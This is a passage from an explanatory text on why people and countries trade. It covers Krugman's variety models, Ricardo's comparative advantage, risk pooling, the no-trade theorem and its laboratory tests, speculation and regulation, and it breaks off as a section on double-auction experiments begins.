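3. Each firm then uses α/(1 − θ) hours, so a country with L hours of labour makes n = L(1 − θ)/α goods.

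Suppose the set-up still takes 20 hours and each unit one hour of labour, θ is 0.8, and the country has 100 workers with 100 hours each. Each firm makes 80 units in 100 hours, as the cup-making country did, so the country makes 100 different goods. A unit costs 1.25 hours' wages, so a worker can buy 80 units, or 0.8 of each good.

When this country trades with an identical one, with no transport costs, prices and firm sizes stay the same. Each country still makes 100 goods, but the two make different goods, so everyone can choose from 200. A worker still buys 80 units in total, now 0.4 of each good, and spends half their wage on imports.

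All the gain in this model comes from variety. Doubling the number of goods raises utility by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 per cent. To do as well with the old 100 goods, a worker would need a pay rise of about 19 per cent. If θ were 0.5, the goods would be much more distinct, and the new variety would be worth as much as a doubling of pay. As θ approaches 1, people care less about which good they have, and the gain shrinks towards zero. The gain also depends on set-up costs, because without them each country could make every variety for itself in tiny amounts.

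Krugman called it "unsatisfactory" that trade had no effect on the size of firms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trade and Geography* (2008), the background paper for his Nobel prize, explains that in his earlier model of 1979, customers become more sensitive to price as the choice of goods grows. Firms cut their prices and make more of each good, so people get both more variety and cheaper goods.

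Neither model determines which country makes which goods. The Swedish economist Bertil Ohlin wrote in 1933 that an industry's location "might simply be due to chance". Krugman gives the example of carpets in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Paul Krugman on Why International Trade is Good*. Most American carpet production is near Dalton, Georgia, because in 1896 a teenager there made a tufted bedspread as a wedding present. It started a local craft, which later became the basis of a new way to make carpets.

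Transport costs make the location of production more predictable. In Krugman's 1980 model, firms that pay for transport prefer to produce near their largest group of customers and ship the rest of their output, so a country with unusually many fans of some product tends to export it. This reverses the pattern in the prison camp, where the men who liked cigarettes most bought them from men who liked them less.

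### When trade with a weak partner does harm

Identical countries gain from free trade in both of Krugman's models, but unequal countries do not always both gain. Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2025), in *When Autarky Trumps Free and Costless Trade*, studied the 1979 model, in which people stop buying a good once its price passes some limit. They kept one country's productivity fixed and lowered the other's. When the weaker country was unproductive enough, it still gained from trade, but the stronger one would have been better off without it, even with no tariffs or transport costs.

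The harm comes from the loss of domestic products. The weak country's goods take a lot of labour to make, so people in the strong country buy only a little of each, which is worth barely more to them than it costs. The strong country's firms grow by exporting, but its labour force does not grow, so fewer firms can survive. People then lose some products that they used to buy in large amounts and valued well above the price. No household takes this loss into account, because its purchases are too small to affect whether a firm survives.

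Each purchase benefits both the buyer and the seller, but together the purchases leave the strong country worse off, just as the smokers who sold their food created a problem for the camp hospital. The loss does not occur in Krugman's 1980 model, where people buy at least a little of every good at any price. Economists have relied heavily on this model because it is easier to solve, and Morgan and colleagues think that is why nobody noticed the loss sooner.

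### Ricardo's comparative advantage

Before Krugman, economists mostly explained trade by differences between countries. The classic argument is comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century, with England making cloth and Portugal making wine. These invented figures show how it works:

| Hours needed to make | One barrel of wine | One bolt of cloth |
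|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1 | 2 |
| England | 6 | 3 |

Portugal is better at making both goods, yet both countries can gain from trade without anyone working longer. Suppose they trade one barrel of wine for one bolt of cloth. Portugal makes one bolt fewer, uses the two hours this frees to make two more barrels, and sends one of these to England for a bolt. It then has as much cloth as before and one more barrel of wine. England makes one barrel fewer, uses the six hours this frees to make two more bolts, and sends one to Portugal for a barrel. It then has as much wine as before and one more bolt of cloth.

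To make another bolt of cloth, Portugal has to give up two barrels of wine and England only half a barrel, so both can gain from trade. Mason (2026) states in *Comparative Advantage Revisited* that both countries can benefit unless the ratio of labour needed for cloth to labour needed for wine is exactly the same in both. If England needed three hours for wine and six for cloth, it would be three times slower than Portugal at both. Both countries would then give up two barrels for each bolt, so neither could gain from trade.

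Ricardo's gain therefore shrinks as countries become more alike, and identical countries have none. Portugal and England gain from the first barrel they trade, but in the example with cups and plates, the countries gain only when each stops making one of the goods entirely.

Trade can happen for both reasons at once. Krugman (1981), in *Intraindustry Specialization and the Gains from Trade*, modelled two industries, each with its own kind of worker. One country has more workers of the first kind, and the other is its mirror image. A number z measures their similarity, from close to 0 for very different countries to 1 for identical ones. Trade is half of national income however similar the countries are, but the share of it that is two-way exchange within an industry equals z. Both kinds of worker gain from trade between similar countries. If the countries are very different, though, the kind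 that was scarce at home can lose.

### What countries actually trade

Economists measure two-way trade with the Grubel-Lloyd index. They add up the gaps between exports and imports in each industry, divide the sum by total trade, and subtract the result from 1. If Germany sells France €60 million of a product and buys €40 million of it from France, the index for that product is 1 − 20/100, or 0.8. If trade goes only one way, the index is zero.

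In *Intra-industry trade* (2026), Czarny, Folfas and Szarek-Piaskowska calculated the index for about 150 countries, using the most detailed product categories in the United Nations trade database. Two-way trade made up about 32 per cent of world trade in 2000, 26 per cent in 2012 and 2013, and 29 per cent in 2022. It was about half of trade between France and Germany and 45 or 46 per cent of trade between the United States and Canada. By Canada's records, it was only 8 per cent of Canadian trade with Japan in 2022.

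The figures depend heavily on how finely statisticians divide products. An earlier study that Czarny and colleagues describe put the world share in 2006 at 27 per cent with detailed categories and 44 per cent with broad ones. *Key statistics and trends in international trade 2024* (2025), from the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, uses broad categories and covers only manufactured goods. It gives 54 per cent for trade among developed countries in 2023 and 8 per cent for trade within Africa.

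This pattern fits Krugman's explanation, but other explanations fit it too. Broad categories can put quite different products in one industry. Much two-way trade is also in parts that firms ship between countries at different stages of production, which has less to do with shoppers' taste for variety. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the economists David Hummels and James Levinsohn found that the theory predicted trade between poorer countries well, even though those countries hardly traded the kind of products it was about, so something else apparently explained much of the pattern. Later studies were more favorable to the theory. One found that about a third of industries had increasing returns, and another that scale and differences in resources together explained trade best.

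In his Nobel lecture, *The Increasing Returns Revolution in Trade and Geography* (2008), Krugman said that "the old trade theory", based on comparative advantage, "has regained relevance". He contrasted Britain before the First World War, which mostly exported manufactured goods and imported raw materials, with Britain in 1990, which mostly exported and imported manufactured goods. His theory suited the later pattern, but by then trade with poorer countries was starting to grow quickly. Workers in America's main trading partners earned on average 81 per cent of American pay in 1990 but 65 per cent in 2005, largely because of growing trade with China and Mexico. In 2006, for the first time, the United States traded more manufactured goods with developing countries than with rich ones.

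Pflüger and Tabuchi (2016), in *Comparative Advantage and Agglomeration of Economic Activity*, agree that comparative advantage "is back" and point to China's rise. The fall in the share of two-way trade since 2000 is consistent with this, but three percentage points in 22 years is too small a drop to be a return to the trade Ricardo described. France and Germany still sell each other similar goods on a huge scale.

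### Removing the reasons for trade between people

The same question arises for individuals. One way to find out why they trade is to imagine a society and remove the possible reasons one by one.

Suppose everyone had the same tastes, so that nobody swapped an apple for an orange because they preferred oranges. Most trade would survive, because swapping only rearranges existing goods, and trade must have something to do with why people today have vastly more goods than hunter-gatherers had. Suppose also that people could switch jobs without losing any time and travel instantly to any mine or field. Suppose they were genetically identical, so that nobody had more talent for mining or baking. Finally, suppose they could download any skill into their heads for free, so that years of practice gave no advantage.

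Even if everyone could mine their own iron, they would still have several reasons to trade. A person who wants iron also needs a pickaxe, a truck and a smelter, and it would make little sense for everyone to build their own. Someone also has to discover that iron is useful and work out how to extract it. A large video game takes centuries of combined work to create, but another copy costs almost nothing. Some goods take so many steps to make that one person could not finish them in a lifetime. Even with instant travel, the mine has to be big enough for everyone who wants to use it at once. And people who start with the same tastes may still end up with different amounts of apples and oranges, as the frontiersmen did with their animals.

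Equipment and inventions are set-up costs, like the 20 hours in the example with cups and plates. Learning a trade is also a set-up cost, which is why free downloads removed an important reason to specialise. In his interview with Mounk, Krugman says that even identical people would take up different occupations, because mastering a skill takes time. His industrial example is car plants, which need to make roughly 200,000 or 300,000 cars to be efficient.

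Trade is only one way to get these savings. A family can share a ladder, and a planner could assign each person a job. Trade gives people a reason to make more of something than they need, and it works between strangers.

### Two farmers who share their risks

Chance gives identical people another reason to trade, even if they produce nothing together. Suppose two farmers have the same land, skills and tastes. Each has an even chance of harvesting 100 sacks of grain or none, independently of the other. A farmer who eats c sacks gets utility √c, so an extra sack matters much more to a hungry farmer than to one with plenty.

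A farmer alone gets √100 = 10 half the time and zero the other half, an average of 5.0. The farmers could instead agree, before planting, to split whatever they harvest.

| Harvests | Probability | Each farmer's share | Each farmer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 1/4 | 100 | 10 |
| One good, one bad | 1/2 | 50 | 7.07 |
| Both bad | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The average is now ¼ × 10 + ½ × 7.07, or about 6.04. Pooling produces no extra grain, and each farmer still gets 50 sacks on average. But a farmer alone would accept a guaranteed 25 sacks in place of the gamble, while a farmer in the pool would want about 36. With many farmers in the pool, each would get close to 50 sacks almost every year.

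The farmers gain from pooling only if their harvests are at least partly independent. If the same drought ruins both farms, they have nothing to share, and the average falls back to 5.0. The farmers must also dislike risk. If utility rose in proportion to the number of sacks, they would be indifferent between pooling and farming alone.

They have to agree before the harvest, because afterwards a farmer with 100 sacks has no selfish reason to give 50 of them to a neighbour who has nothing to offer in return. So the deal needs enforcement, as Sam's advance purchases of sugar did. Without a court, the prospect of future business may be enough to enforce it. Giving up 50 sacks lowers the lucky farmer's utility by 2.93 units this year, and the pool is worth 1.04 units in each later year. If cheating ends the arrangement for good, sharing is better for a farmer who gives each year at least 74 per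 cent of the weight of the year before.

These farmers agree about the odds, unlike people who bet because their beliefs differ. They are essentially identical when they make the deal, but a promise of grain from one farm is a different good from a promise of grain from the other. Each farmer starts with a claim to all of his own harvest and none of the other's, and they trade half for half.

Trade therefore requires people's situations to differ when goods change hands, but not when they decide to trade. At the exchange, one party has cups and the other plates, or one has a full barn and the other an empty one. They may have inherited that difference, created it by specialising, or ended up with it by chance.

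## Two people offered a swap of objects of unknown value

Radford's smoker knew how much he liked cigarettes, and the two farmers agreed about their chances of a good harvest. Trade is harder to explain when the object is worth the same to everyone but people have different clues about its value. A share in a company is largely like this, because it pays the same dividend to whoever owns it.

*On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade* (Magnani and Oprea, 2026) studies perhaps the simplest market of this kind. Suppose Ruth has a red object and Ben a blue one. A computer has picked one of the two colours at random. The object of that colour pays its final owner $10 and the other pays $2. Ruth and Ben each get a private clue, either red or blue, that matches the computer's choice 70 per cent of the time. Each then decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to agree to a swap. If both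 agree, they exchange objects and each pays a $2 fee to the experimenters. Otherwise they keep what they have.

### Why the other person's agreement is bad news

Suppose Ruth's clue is blue. Ben's object then has a 70 per cent chance of being the $10 one, so it is worth $7.60 on average, or $5.60 after the fee. Her own is worth $4.40 on average, so swapping seems to gain her $1.20.

This calculation leaves out Ben's decision. If he reasons as Ruth has just done, he agrees only when his own clue is red. Out of every 100 occasions on which Ruth's clue is blue, these are the possibilities:

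| | Ben's clue is red, so he agrees | Ben's clue is blue, so he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Blue object pays $10 | 21 | 49 |
| Red object pays $10 | 21 | 9 |

Ruth would gain a lot by getting the blue object when both clues are blue, but in that case Ben keeps it. They swap only when their clues disagree, and then each object is equally likely to be the good one. Both are worth $6 on average, so Ruth and Ben each pay $2 for a swap that brings them no average gain.

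Economists call this adverse selection. The people most willing to trade an object away tend to be those who know something bad about it, so a partner's willingness to swap is a reason to value their object less.

Ben could follow some other rule, such as always agreeing. Ruth would then learn nothing from his agreement and should swap whenever her clue is blue. But Ben would lose money, because he would often give up the better object. Magnani and Oprea prove that people cannot trade if each responds sensibly to what the other does. Ruth will pay the fee only if blue is the better object on more than half of the occasions when both agree, and Ben only if red is, so both conditions cannot hold at once. The argument does not depend on how either feels about risk, because each ends up with a $10 object or a $2 one whether they swap or not.

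### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a much more general result that holds for any number of traders and any voluntary way of trading, under four conditions.

- Efficient start: the allocation is already Pareto-efficient before anyone receives private information.
- Dislike of risk: no trader prefers a gamble to a certain amount equal to its average. Economists call people who strictly prefer the certain amount risk-averse.
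- Common prior: all the traders held the same probabilities before any of them received private information.
- Common knowledge: when they trade, everyone knows that the trade is possible and acceptable to all, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If they are all risk-averse, they do not trade. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

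The proof works by going back to the time before the information arrived.

1. Call the proposed trade T, and let E be the set of circumstances that the traders' common knowledge leaves open. Everyone finds T acceptable throughout E, whatever private information they have there.
2. Suppose that someone strictly prefers T to not trading.
3. Imagine that, before receiving any information, the traders had signed a contract to carry out T if E happened and otherwise do nothing. They could have kept to it, since all of them would know whether E had happened.
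4. Each trader's expected benefit from the contract is an average over all the information they might receive. The benefit is zero outside E and never negative inside it, and for at least one trader the average is positive.
5. This contract may make payments depend on the private information itself. The traders can replace each such payment with its average. Nobody loses by this, because they agree on how to read the information and none of them likes extra risk.
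6. The new contract is a Pareto improvement that was available at the start. That contradicts the first condition, so nobody strictly prefers T.
7. If all the traders are risk-averse and T would change anything, they would all be better off carrying out half of T than not trading. That contradicts the first condition too, so T must be no trade at all.

The proof works under a slightly weaker assumption than a common prior. Two grain traders can disagree about the chance of a drought, provided they agree on how likely a gloomy crop report would be in a drought year and in a normal one. They will already have made any bets they wanted to make because of their disagreement, and the report gives them no reason to make another.

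### Knowing that the other person will accept

The fourth condition is easy to underestimate. Milgrom and Stokey illustrate it with a bet between two people, retold here as a bet on a harvest. The second trader pays the first $1 if the harvest is good, and the first pays the second $1 if it is poor. One of five crop reports has arrived, but each trader can only narrow down which one it is.

| Report | Chance of this report and a good harvest | Chance of this report and a poor harvest | First trader knows it is | Second trader knows it is |
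|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the report is 3. The first trader knows it is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of a good harvest at two-thirds. The second knows it is 2 or 3 and puts the chance of a poor harvest at two-thirds. Both want to bet. The first trader can work out that the second will want to bet whether the report is 3 or 4, so the first seems to learn nothing from the second's acceptance.

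A more careful trader also considers when the other would accept. If the report is 1, the second trader knows it and refuses. So if the first trader knows only that the report is 1 or 2, the second's acceptance means it is 2. The bet is then bad for the first trader, who should refuse. Similarly, the first trader would refuse if the report were 5, so the second should refuse when they know only that it is 4 or 5. Both would then accept only if the report is 3, when the harvest is equally likely to be good or poor, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn the bet down.

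At first each trader knew that the other was willing to bet, but this was not common knowledge. As far as the first trader knew, the report might have been 4. If it had been 4, the second trader would have thought it might be 5, in which case the first would have refused.

Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, gives a shorter argument that applies to a market where traders only pass money among themselves. Traders can stay out, so they trade only if they expect at least to break even. Each trader's expected gain, averaged over all the private information they might have at the current price, is therefore zero or more. The traders' gains and losses add up to zero, so each of these averages must be zero. Since a trader's expected gain is never negative, it can average zero only if it is zero whatever their information. No trader can expect a gain,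 so the risk-averse ones stay out.

Tirole gives the example of a seminar speaker who has just stated a proposition that may be false. Audience members who know nothing about it will not bet against someone who has worked on it. Only people with a counterexample in mind are willing to bet, so the speaker should refuse every bet.

### What people did

Magnani and Oprea tested the red and blue object swap on 250 people online. Participants said in advance what they would do for each possible clue, and received no feedback while deciding. When their own clue favoured the other object, 66 per cent agreed to swap.

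The researchers suspected that participants might ignore what the other person's agreement implied, give their own clue too much weight, or make careless or random choices. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers sometimes showed participants both clues.

| Participant's own clue favours | Other person's clue favours | Which shortcuts could lead to a swap | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
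| The other object | Not shown | All three | 66% |
| The other object | The participant's object | Too much weight on own clue, or random choice | 32% |
| The participant's object | The other object | Random choice | 18% |

In the bottom two rows participants had one clue for each object, so sensible people would make the same choice in both, but nearly twice as many agreed to swap when the clue in favour of swapping was their own. The first row differs from the second only in that participants were not told that the other person would agree only with a contrary clue, which they could have worked out. The share agreeing was twice as high in the first row. In all three tasks where only random choice could explain a swap, the share agreeing was 10 to 20 per cent.

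Magnani and Oprea estimate that between 33 and 54 per cent of participants ignored what the other person's agreement to swap implied, and that between 14 and 32 per cent gave their own clue too much weight. The lower figures, unlike the upper ones, exclude trade that another shortcut might explain. An overlapping 33 per cent swapped at least once when only random choice could explain it, although just five people did so in all three tasks.

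Because the mistakes overlap, correcting one may not reduce trade much. In the researchers' statistical model, ignoring the other person's agreement would by itself make everyone swap, but correcting that mistake while the other two remain lowers trade by only about 6 percentage points.

Participants who had answered every question about the rules correctly swapped about as often as the rest. People with higher scores on a reasoning test swapped slightly more. Participants' opinion of the other person's ability made no difference, so most of them probably did not dismiss the other person's choice as foolish and uninformative.

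### Overconfidence

A popular explanation for heavy trading is that people overrate their own information. If two traders each think their own clues are better, they disagree about how to read the evidence, so the no-trade theorem does not apply to them.

Magnani and Oprea tested this by making the accuracy of a clue depend on how many of six visual puzzles its owner solved. A clue was 50 per cent accurate if its owner solved none, and 7 percentage points more accurate for each one solved. This increased the weight people gave their own clues. With one clue for each object, 50 per cent agreed to swap when the clue in favour was their own, up from 32 per cent. Many were also overconfident. When asked to predict the scores, 40 per cent expected to beat the other person and only 22 per cent expected to lose.

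But the extra weight people gave their own clues was not linked to overconfidence. Each additional puzzle by which participants expected to beat the other person had an estimated effect on trading of 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.743). The researchers conclude that people pay more attention to a clue they have earned, whatever they believe about their skill.

This is good evidence against overconfidence as the main cause in this experiment, but the measure of beliefs was rough. Each participant gave one whole-number guess for each score, and errors in such guesses tend to hide a real relationship. The same researchers had concluded that overconfidence was important in an earlier version of the experiment, which did not measure beliefs. Overconfidence could also matter more in a stock market, where people choose whether to take part and can't easily compare their ability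 with that of the person they trade with.

### Learning from losses

In *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008) ran several versions of a market with 280 people, mostly students. An asset was worth the sum of two clues and a random amount, and each person normally saw one of the clues. Everyone named a price at which they would buy and a price at which they would sell. If one person's buying price was above another's selling price, the two traded at the midpoint. To give people time to learn, the market ran for 30 rounds, and after each one they saw the true value and what they had won or lost.

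In some of these markets the experimenters also paid each side 5 pence per trade, which created real gains. In the first few rounds people traded about equally often with and without this bonus. Later, trade fell substantially in the markets without it and held steady in the others. People who had lost money became more cautious and left a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. Trade fell most where the private clues, rather than luck, explained most of the asset's value, which made losses larger and harder to blame on chance.

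In *No trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2010), a seller and a buyer each had a private signal, and the two signals together determined an asset's exact value. The pairs traded between 19 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on how the signals combined and on the rules for bargaining. These rates are not directly comparable with Magnani and Oprea's 66 per cent, which is the share of people willing to swap after a discouraging clue. A swap needs two willing people, so at the rates Magnani and Oprea observed, only about 13 to 18 per cent of random pairs would exchange objects.

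Results from simple betting games vary too. Angrisani and colleagues describe one experiment in which people bet often and cut back only slowly, and a repeat, with higher stakes and other changes, in which people bet much less. Together these studies suggest that people seldom work out the no-trade argument for themselves but can learn much of it from quick, clear losses. Investors' losses are often neither quick nor clear, since a fall in share price could always be bad luck.

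### Who would pay for information

If everyone did work out the argument, traders' private information could become worthless to them. Milgrom and Stokey show that prices can change even when nobody trades. When markets reopen after traders have received private information, there is an equilibrium in which prices move enough to reveal all of it, so anyone can learn it from the price.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), asked who would pay to gather information if prices revealed all of it. A trader who paid for research would do no better than one who had not, so nobody would pay. But then prices would reveal nothing, and paying would become worthwhile. Neither situation can last, so the market has no equilibrium.

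Their solution was to make the supply of the asset vary at random. When the price is high, uninformed traders cannot tell whether others have good news or there is simply less of the asset to go round. Informed traders therefore keep some of their advantage, on average buying when the asset is cheap and selling when it is expensive. As more people pay for information, prices reveal more and the advantage shrinks, until paying is no better than not paying. In their worked model, as long as some but not all traders are informed, this happens when

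ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where ρ² measures how closely the price follows the purchased information, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. The cost of the information is c, and a is the traders' dislike of risk. The quality of the information is n, the variation in the asset's return that it predicts divided by the variation that nobody can predict. If a × c is 0.1 and n is 1, ρ² is about 0.78.

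The formula does not include the amount of random variation in supply. More variation would make prices less informative, but more people would then buy information until prices were as informative as before. With no variation, the market again has no equilibrium.

### Traders with other reasons to trade

Many models of financial markets get this random variation from noise traders, people who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to private information about the asset, such as needing cash for a house or wanting to invest a bonus. Albert Kyle published an influential model of this kind in 1985, as did Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom.

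Suppose, for example, that an asset is equally likely to be worth $10 or $2. Out of every 100 customers who come to a dealer, 20 know the value, and the other 80 don't and are equally likely to buy or sell. If the value is $10, 60 customers buy. If it is $2, only 40 do. So when a customer wants to buy, there is a 60 per cent chance that the asset is worth $10, and the dealer must charge $6.80 to break even. By the same reasoning, the dealer can pay a seller only $5.20.

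Informed customers gain $3.20 each and uninformed ones lose 80 cents each on average, so the 20 informed customers gain $64 in total and the other 80 lose $64. Adverse selection causes the gap between the dealer's two prices, and the gap grows with the share of informed customers. If all 100 knew the value, the dealer would have to charge $10 and pay $2, and no customer would gain by trading.

The 80 uninformed customers may be acting sensibly, since 80 cents can be a fair price for getting cash immediately if they need it. Others may trade by mistake, like the people who swapped against both clues, or to move the price, as some bettors could in the later case about Bitcoin. All of them make trade less dangerous for everyone else. In Magnani and Oprea's experiment, some participants might have agreed to swap because they expected others to choose carelessly, but the researchers calculate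 that there were too few careless choices to make swapping profitable. Agreeing after a discouraging clue still lost about a third of a dollar on average.

### Hedging and better use of an asset

Tirole lists four ways speculation can still arise. Some traders may enjoy risk, some may be irrational or trade at any price, traders may hold different priors, and some may need to reduce, or hedge, a risk they already face.

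The starting allocation is no longer efficient when the owners have risks to hedge. Suppose each person pays a $1 fee to swap, and Ruth has a business that will earn her $8 if red is the winning colour and nothing if blue is. With the red object she ends up with $18 or $2. With the blue one she has $10 either way, or $9 after the fee. Ben is in the opposite position, with a business that earns $8 only if blue wins. When their clues disagree and the odds are even, swapping would replace a gamble that averages $10 with a certain $9 for each of them. A cautious person may well swap. The gains from trade come from Ruth's and Ben's businesses, even though each object still pays the same amount to whoever owns it.

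Bond and Eraslan (2006), in *Information-based trade*, found another way trade can arise, for assets whose value depends on what the owner does with them. Their example is a controlling stake in a company. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and each calls for a different decision. The right decision makes the company worth 2 in good conditions and 1 in bad conditions, and the wrong decision makes it worth nothing. The seller and the buyer each have a private signal of the conditions that is right three times in four.

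The buyer offers 0.8 whatever his signal, and the seller accepts only if her own signal is bad.

- A seller with a bad signal would run the company for bad conditions and expect 0.75, so she prefers 0.8. With a good signal she would expect 1.5 and refuse.
- A buyer whose offer she accepts knows that her signal was bad. If his own is good, the two conditions are equally likely, and he makes the decision suited to good ones and expects 1. If his is bad too, the chance of bad conditions is 90 per cent, and he makes the other decision and expects 0.9.

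Both sides gain even after each has learned what the other's choice implies. The seller's acceptance is bad news about the company, but it helps the buyer run the company. If the owner sells after a bad signal, the company would have been worth 0.75 on average in her hands. The buyer, who then knows both signals, makes it worth about 0.94. If she has a good signal, she keeps the company and learns nothing from him, so trade passes information only from seller to buyer. Bond and Eraslan do not claim that trade is the best way to share information. Their explanation fits a controlling stake better than a small block of shares, whose owner makes no decisions about the company.

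### Ann and Bill's bet

People may also trade because they started with different beliefs, not because they have received different information. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives the example of Ann and Bill, who have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if oil costs more than $100 and Bill will get both if it doesn't.

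Each now expects $1.33 instead of $1, based on their own beliefs. But there are only two dollars whatever happens to the price of oil. If the true chance is p, Ann expects 2p and Bill expects 2(1 − p), which always add up to 2, so no single probability lets both of them gain. If they had to pay anyone to arrange the bet, they would together lose money at every probability.

Ann and Bill do not care about risk, but people who dislike risk can bet too. Suppose instead that each gets utility √x from having x dollars. Given their beliefs, both would most like to bet 60 cents, which leaves the winner with $1.60 and the loser with 40 cents. Each expects utility to rise from 1 to about 1.05. Yet their average utility after the bet is 0.95, whatever the price of oil. They have taken on a risk that neither faced before, whereas the two farmers got rid of one.

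A trade of fruit has the same mathematics as the bet. Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob values a banana as much as two apples. She gives him her banana for his apple, and both are better off. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the bet is still different, because Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil, while nobody can be mistaken about preferring apples.

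They therefore propose a stricter kind of Pareto improvement. A change qualifies if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and if they would all still prefer it under some single shared belief. Alice and Bob's swap passes, but Ann and Bill's bet fails.

The test allows some trades between people who disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry thinks it has a 30 per cent chance. He puts up the $1 million for half the profit, so he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. He would invest at any chance above one in six, and would like the deal even more if he held Agnes's belief, so the deal does not depend on their disagreement.

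Gilboa and colleagues take the large volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that people's beliefs differ. The experiment with red and blue objects weakens this inference. All the participants knew that the two colours were equally likely and how accurate the clues were. Most still agreed to a swap that should have been unattractive. Heavy trading may come from different beliefs, from poor reasoning about the same beliefs, or from both.

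### Should the law treat bets differently?

The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl wanted a regulator to approve new financial products only if people would probably use them more for insurance than for gambling. Duffie (2014) raises three objections to policies against trade based on differing beliefs in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*.

Duffie first argues that the bettors are consenting adults. If Ann and Bill know that they simply disagree and still want to bet, and nobody else gets hurt, he sees no convincing reason to stop them. He sets aside cases in which losses could bring down important financial firms, and he is more open to intervention when gamblers are addicted. Gilboa and colleagues would answer that Ann and Bill's agreement counts for less because at least one of them must be wrong.

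Duffie also doubts that beliefs can be separated from tastes. Ann would make the same choices if she thought the odds were even but a dollar was worth twice as much to her when oil was expensive, perhaps because she heats her house with it. Her bet would then be a hedge. Gilboa and colleagues reply that beliefs are different in practice, since people revise them when they get new information and ask experts about them, as they don't with tastes. That seems right, but a regulator who sees only Ann's trades still can't tell whether she is hedging or believes the odds are uneven.

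The most practical objection is that regulators cannot sort trades by motive. The same order to sell oil contracts might come from a producer protecting its income, a trader who has done useful research, or a gambler. A dealer who buys from a customer in a hurry to sell takes on risk in the hope of a profit, so even this helpful service is a kind of speculation. American law already restricts speculative trading by banks while allowing hedging and dealing with customers, and Duffie doubted that regulators could draw the line well. Drawing it would be harder still on an exchange where computers match thousands of anonymous orders.

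Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, found a difficulty even if a regulator could see everyone's beliefs. They added two people to the example. Cai will have $2 if oil is expensive and 10 cents if it is cheap, and Djal the reverse. Both dislike risk. Cai shares Ann's belief and Djal shares Bill's.

Ann could insure Cai by giving him a dollar if oil is cheap and taking one if it is expensive. Bill could do the opposite for Djal. The people in each deal agree about the odds, so a regulator should allow each one, and it seems reasonable to allow both together. But the four people then end up with exactly the same money as if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. Crès and Tvede argue that a regulator who allows this combination should also allow either the bet or the insurance without the other. They prove that a regulator who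 accepts all three principles must permit every trade that the parties want.

The last principle is open to doubt. When all four people are present, Ann's dollar can go to Cai, who badly needs it if oil is cheap. Without Cai and Djal, the same payments insure nobody. But even if we reject the last principle, the test that Gilboa and colleagues propose still conflicts with the second one. No single belief would make both Ann and Bill want their trades, so two harmless insurance deals fail the test when all four people are judged together. The test therefore works better for a contract between two people than for all the trades on an exchange.

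## Laboratory markets in which traders bid at random

Ruth and Ben had to guess what their objects were worth, but in most laboratory markets the experimenter privately tells each trader what the good is worth to them. Economists therefore know the size of the possible gains from trade and can measure the market's efficiency.

Experimenters have studied the double auction more than any other market. Buyers announce bids, the prices they would pay, and sellers announce asks, the prices they would accept. In the continuous version, anyone can make an offer at any time. A trade happens as soon as a bid is at least as high as an ask, at the price of whichever offer came first. Stock and commodity exchanges use similar rules.

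### Four buyers and four sellers

To create gains from trade, the experimenter gives each buyer a card with a value on it and each seller a card with a cost. These serve as their reservation values for a fictitious good. Suppose these are the cards:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value | $10 | $8 | $6 | $4 |
| Seller's cost | $1 | $3 | $5 | $7 |
| Value minus cost | $9 | $5 | $1 | −$3 |

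At a competitive price, as many people want to buy as want to sell. At $4.50 there are three willing buyers but only two willing sellers, and at $6.50 there are two buyers and three sellers. At any price between $5 and $6 there are three of each. Together they gain $9 + $5 + $1 = $15, the most this group can gain.

The total gain is the sum of the buyers' values minus the sum of the sellers' costs, so it depends on which people trade, not on who trades with whom. It is highest when only the $4 buyer and the $7 seller stay out. Suppose instead that the $10 buyer meets the $7 seller, the $8 buyer meets the $5 seller, the $6 buyer meets the $3 seller and the $4 buyer meets the $1 seller. Every pair can agree on a price and gain $3. The group makes four trades instead of three but gains $12 instead of $15, so efficiency is 80 per cent.

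Each trader knows only one card and cannot see this table. The experiment tests whether the traders still find the right three trades.

### Chamberlin's and Smith's students

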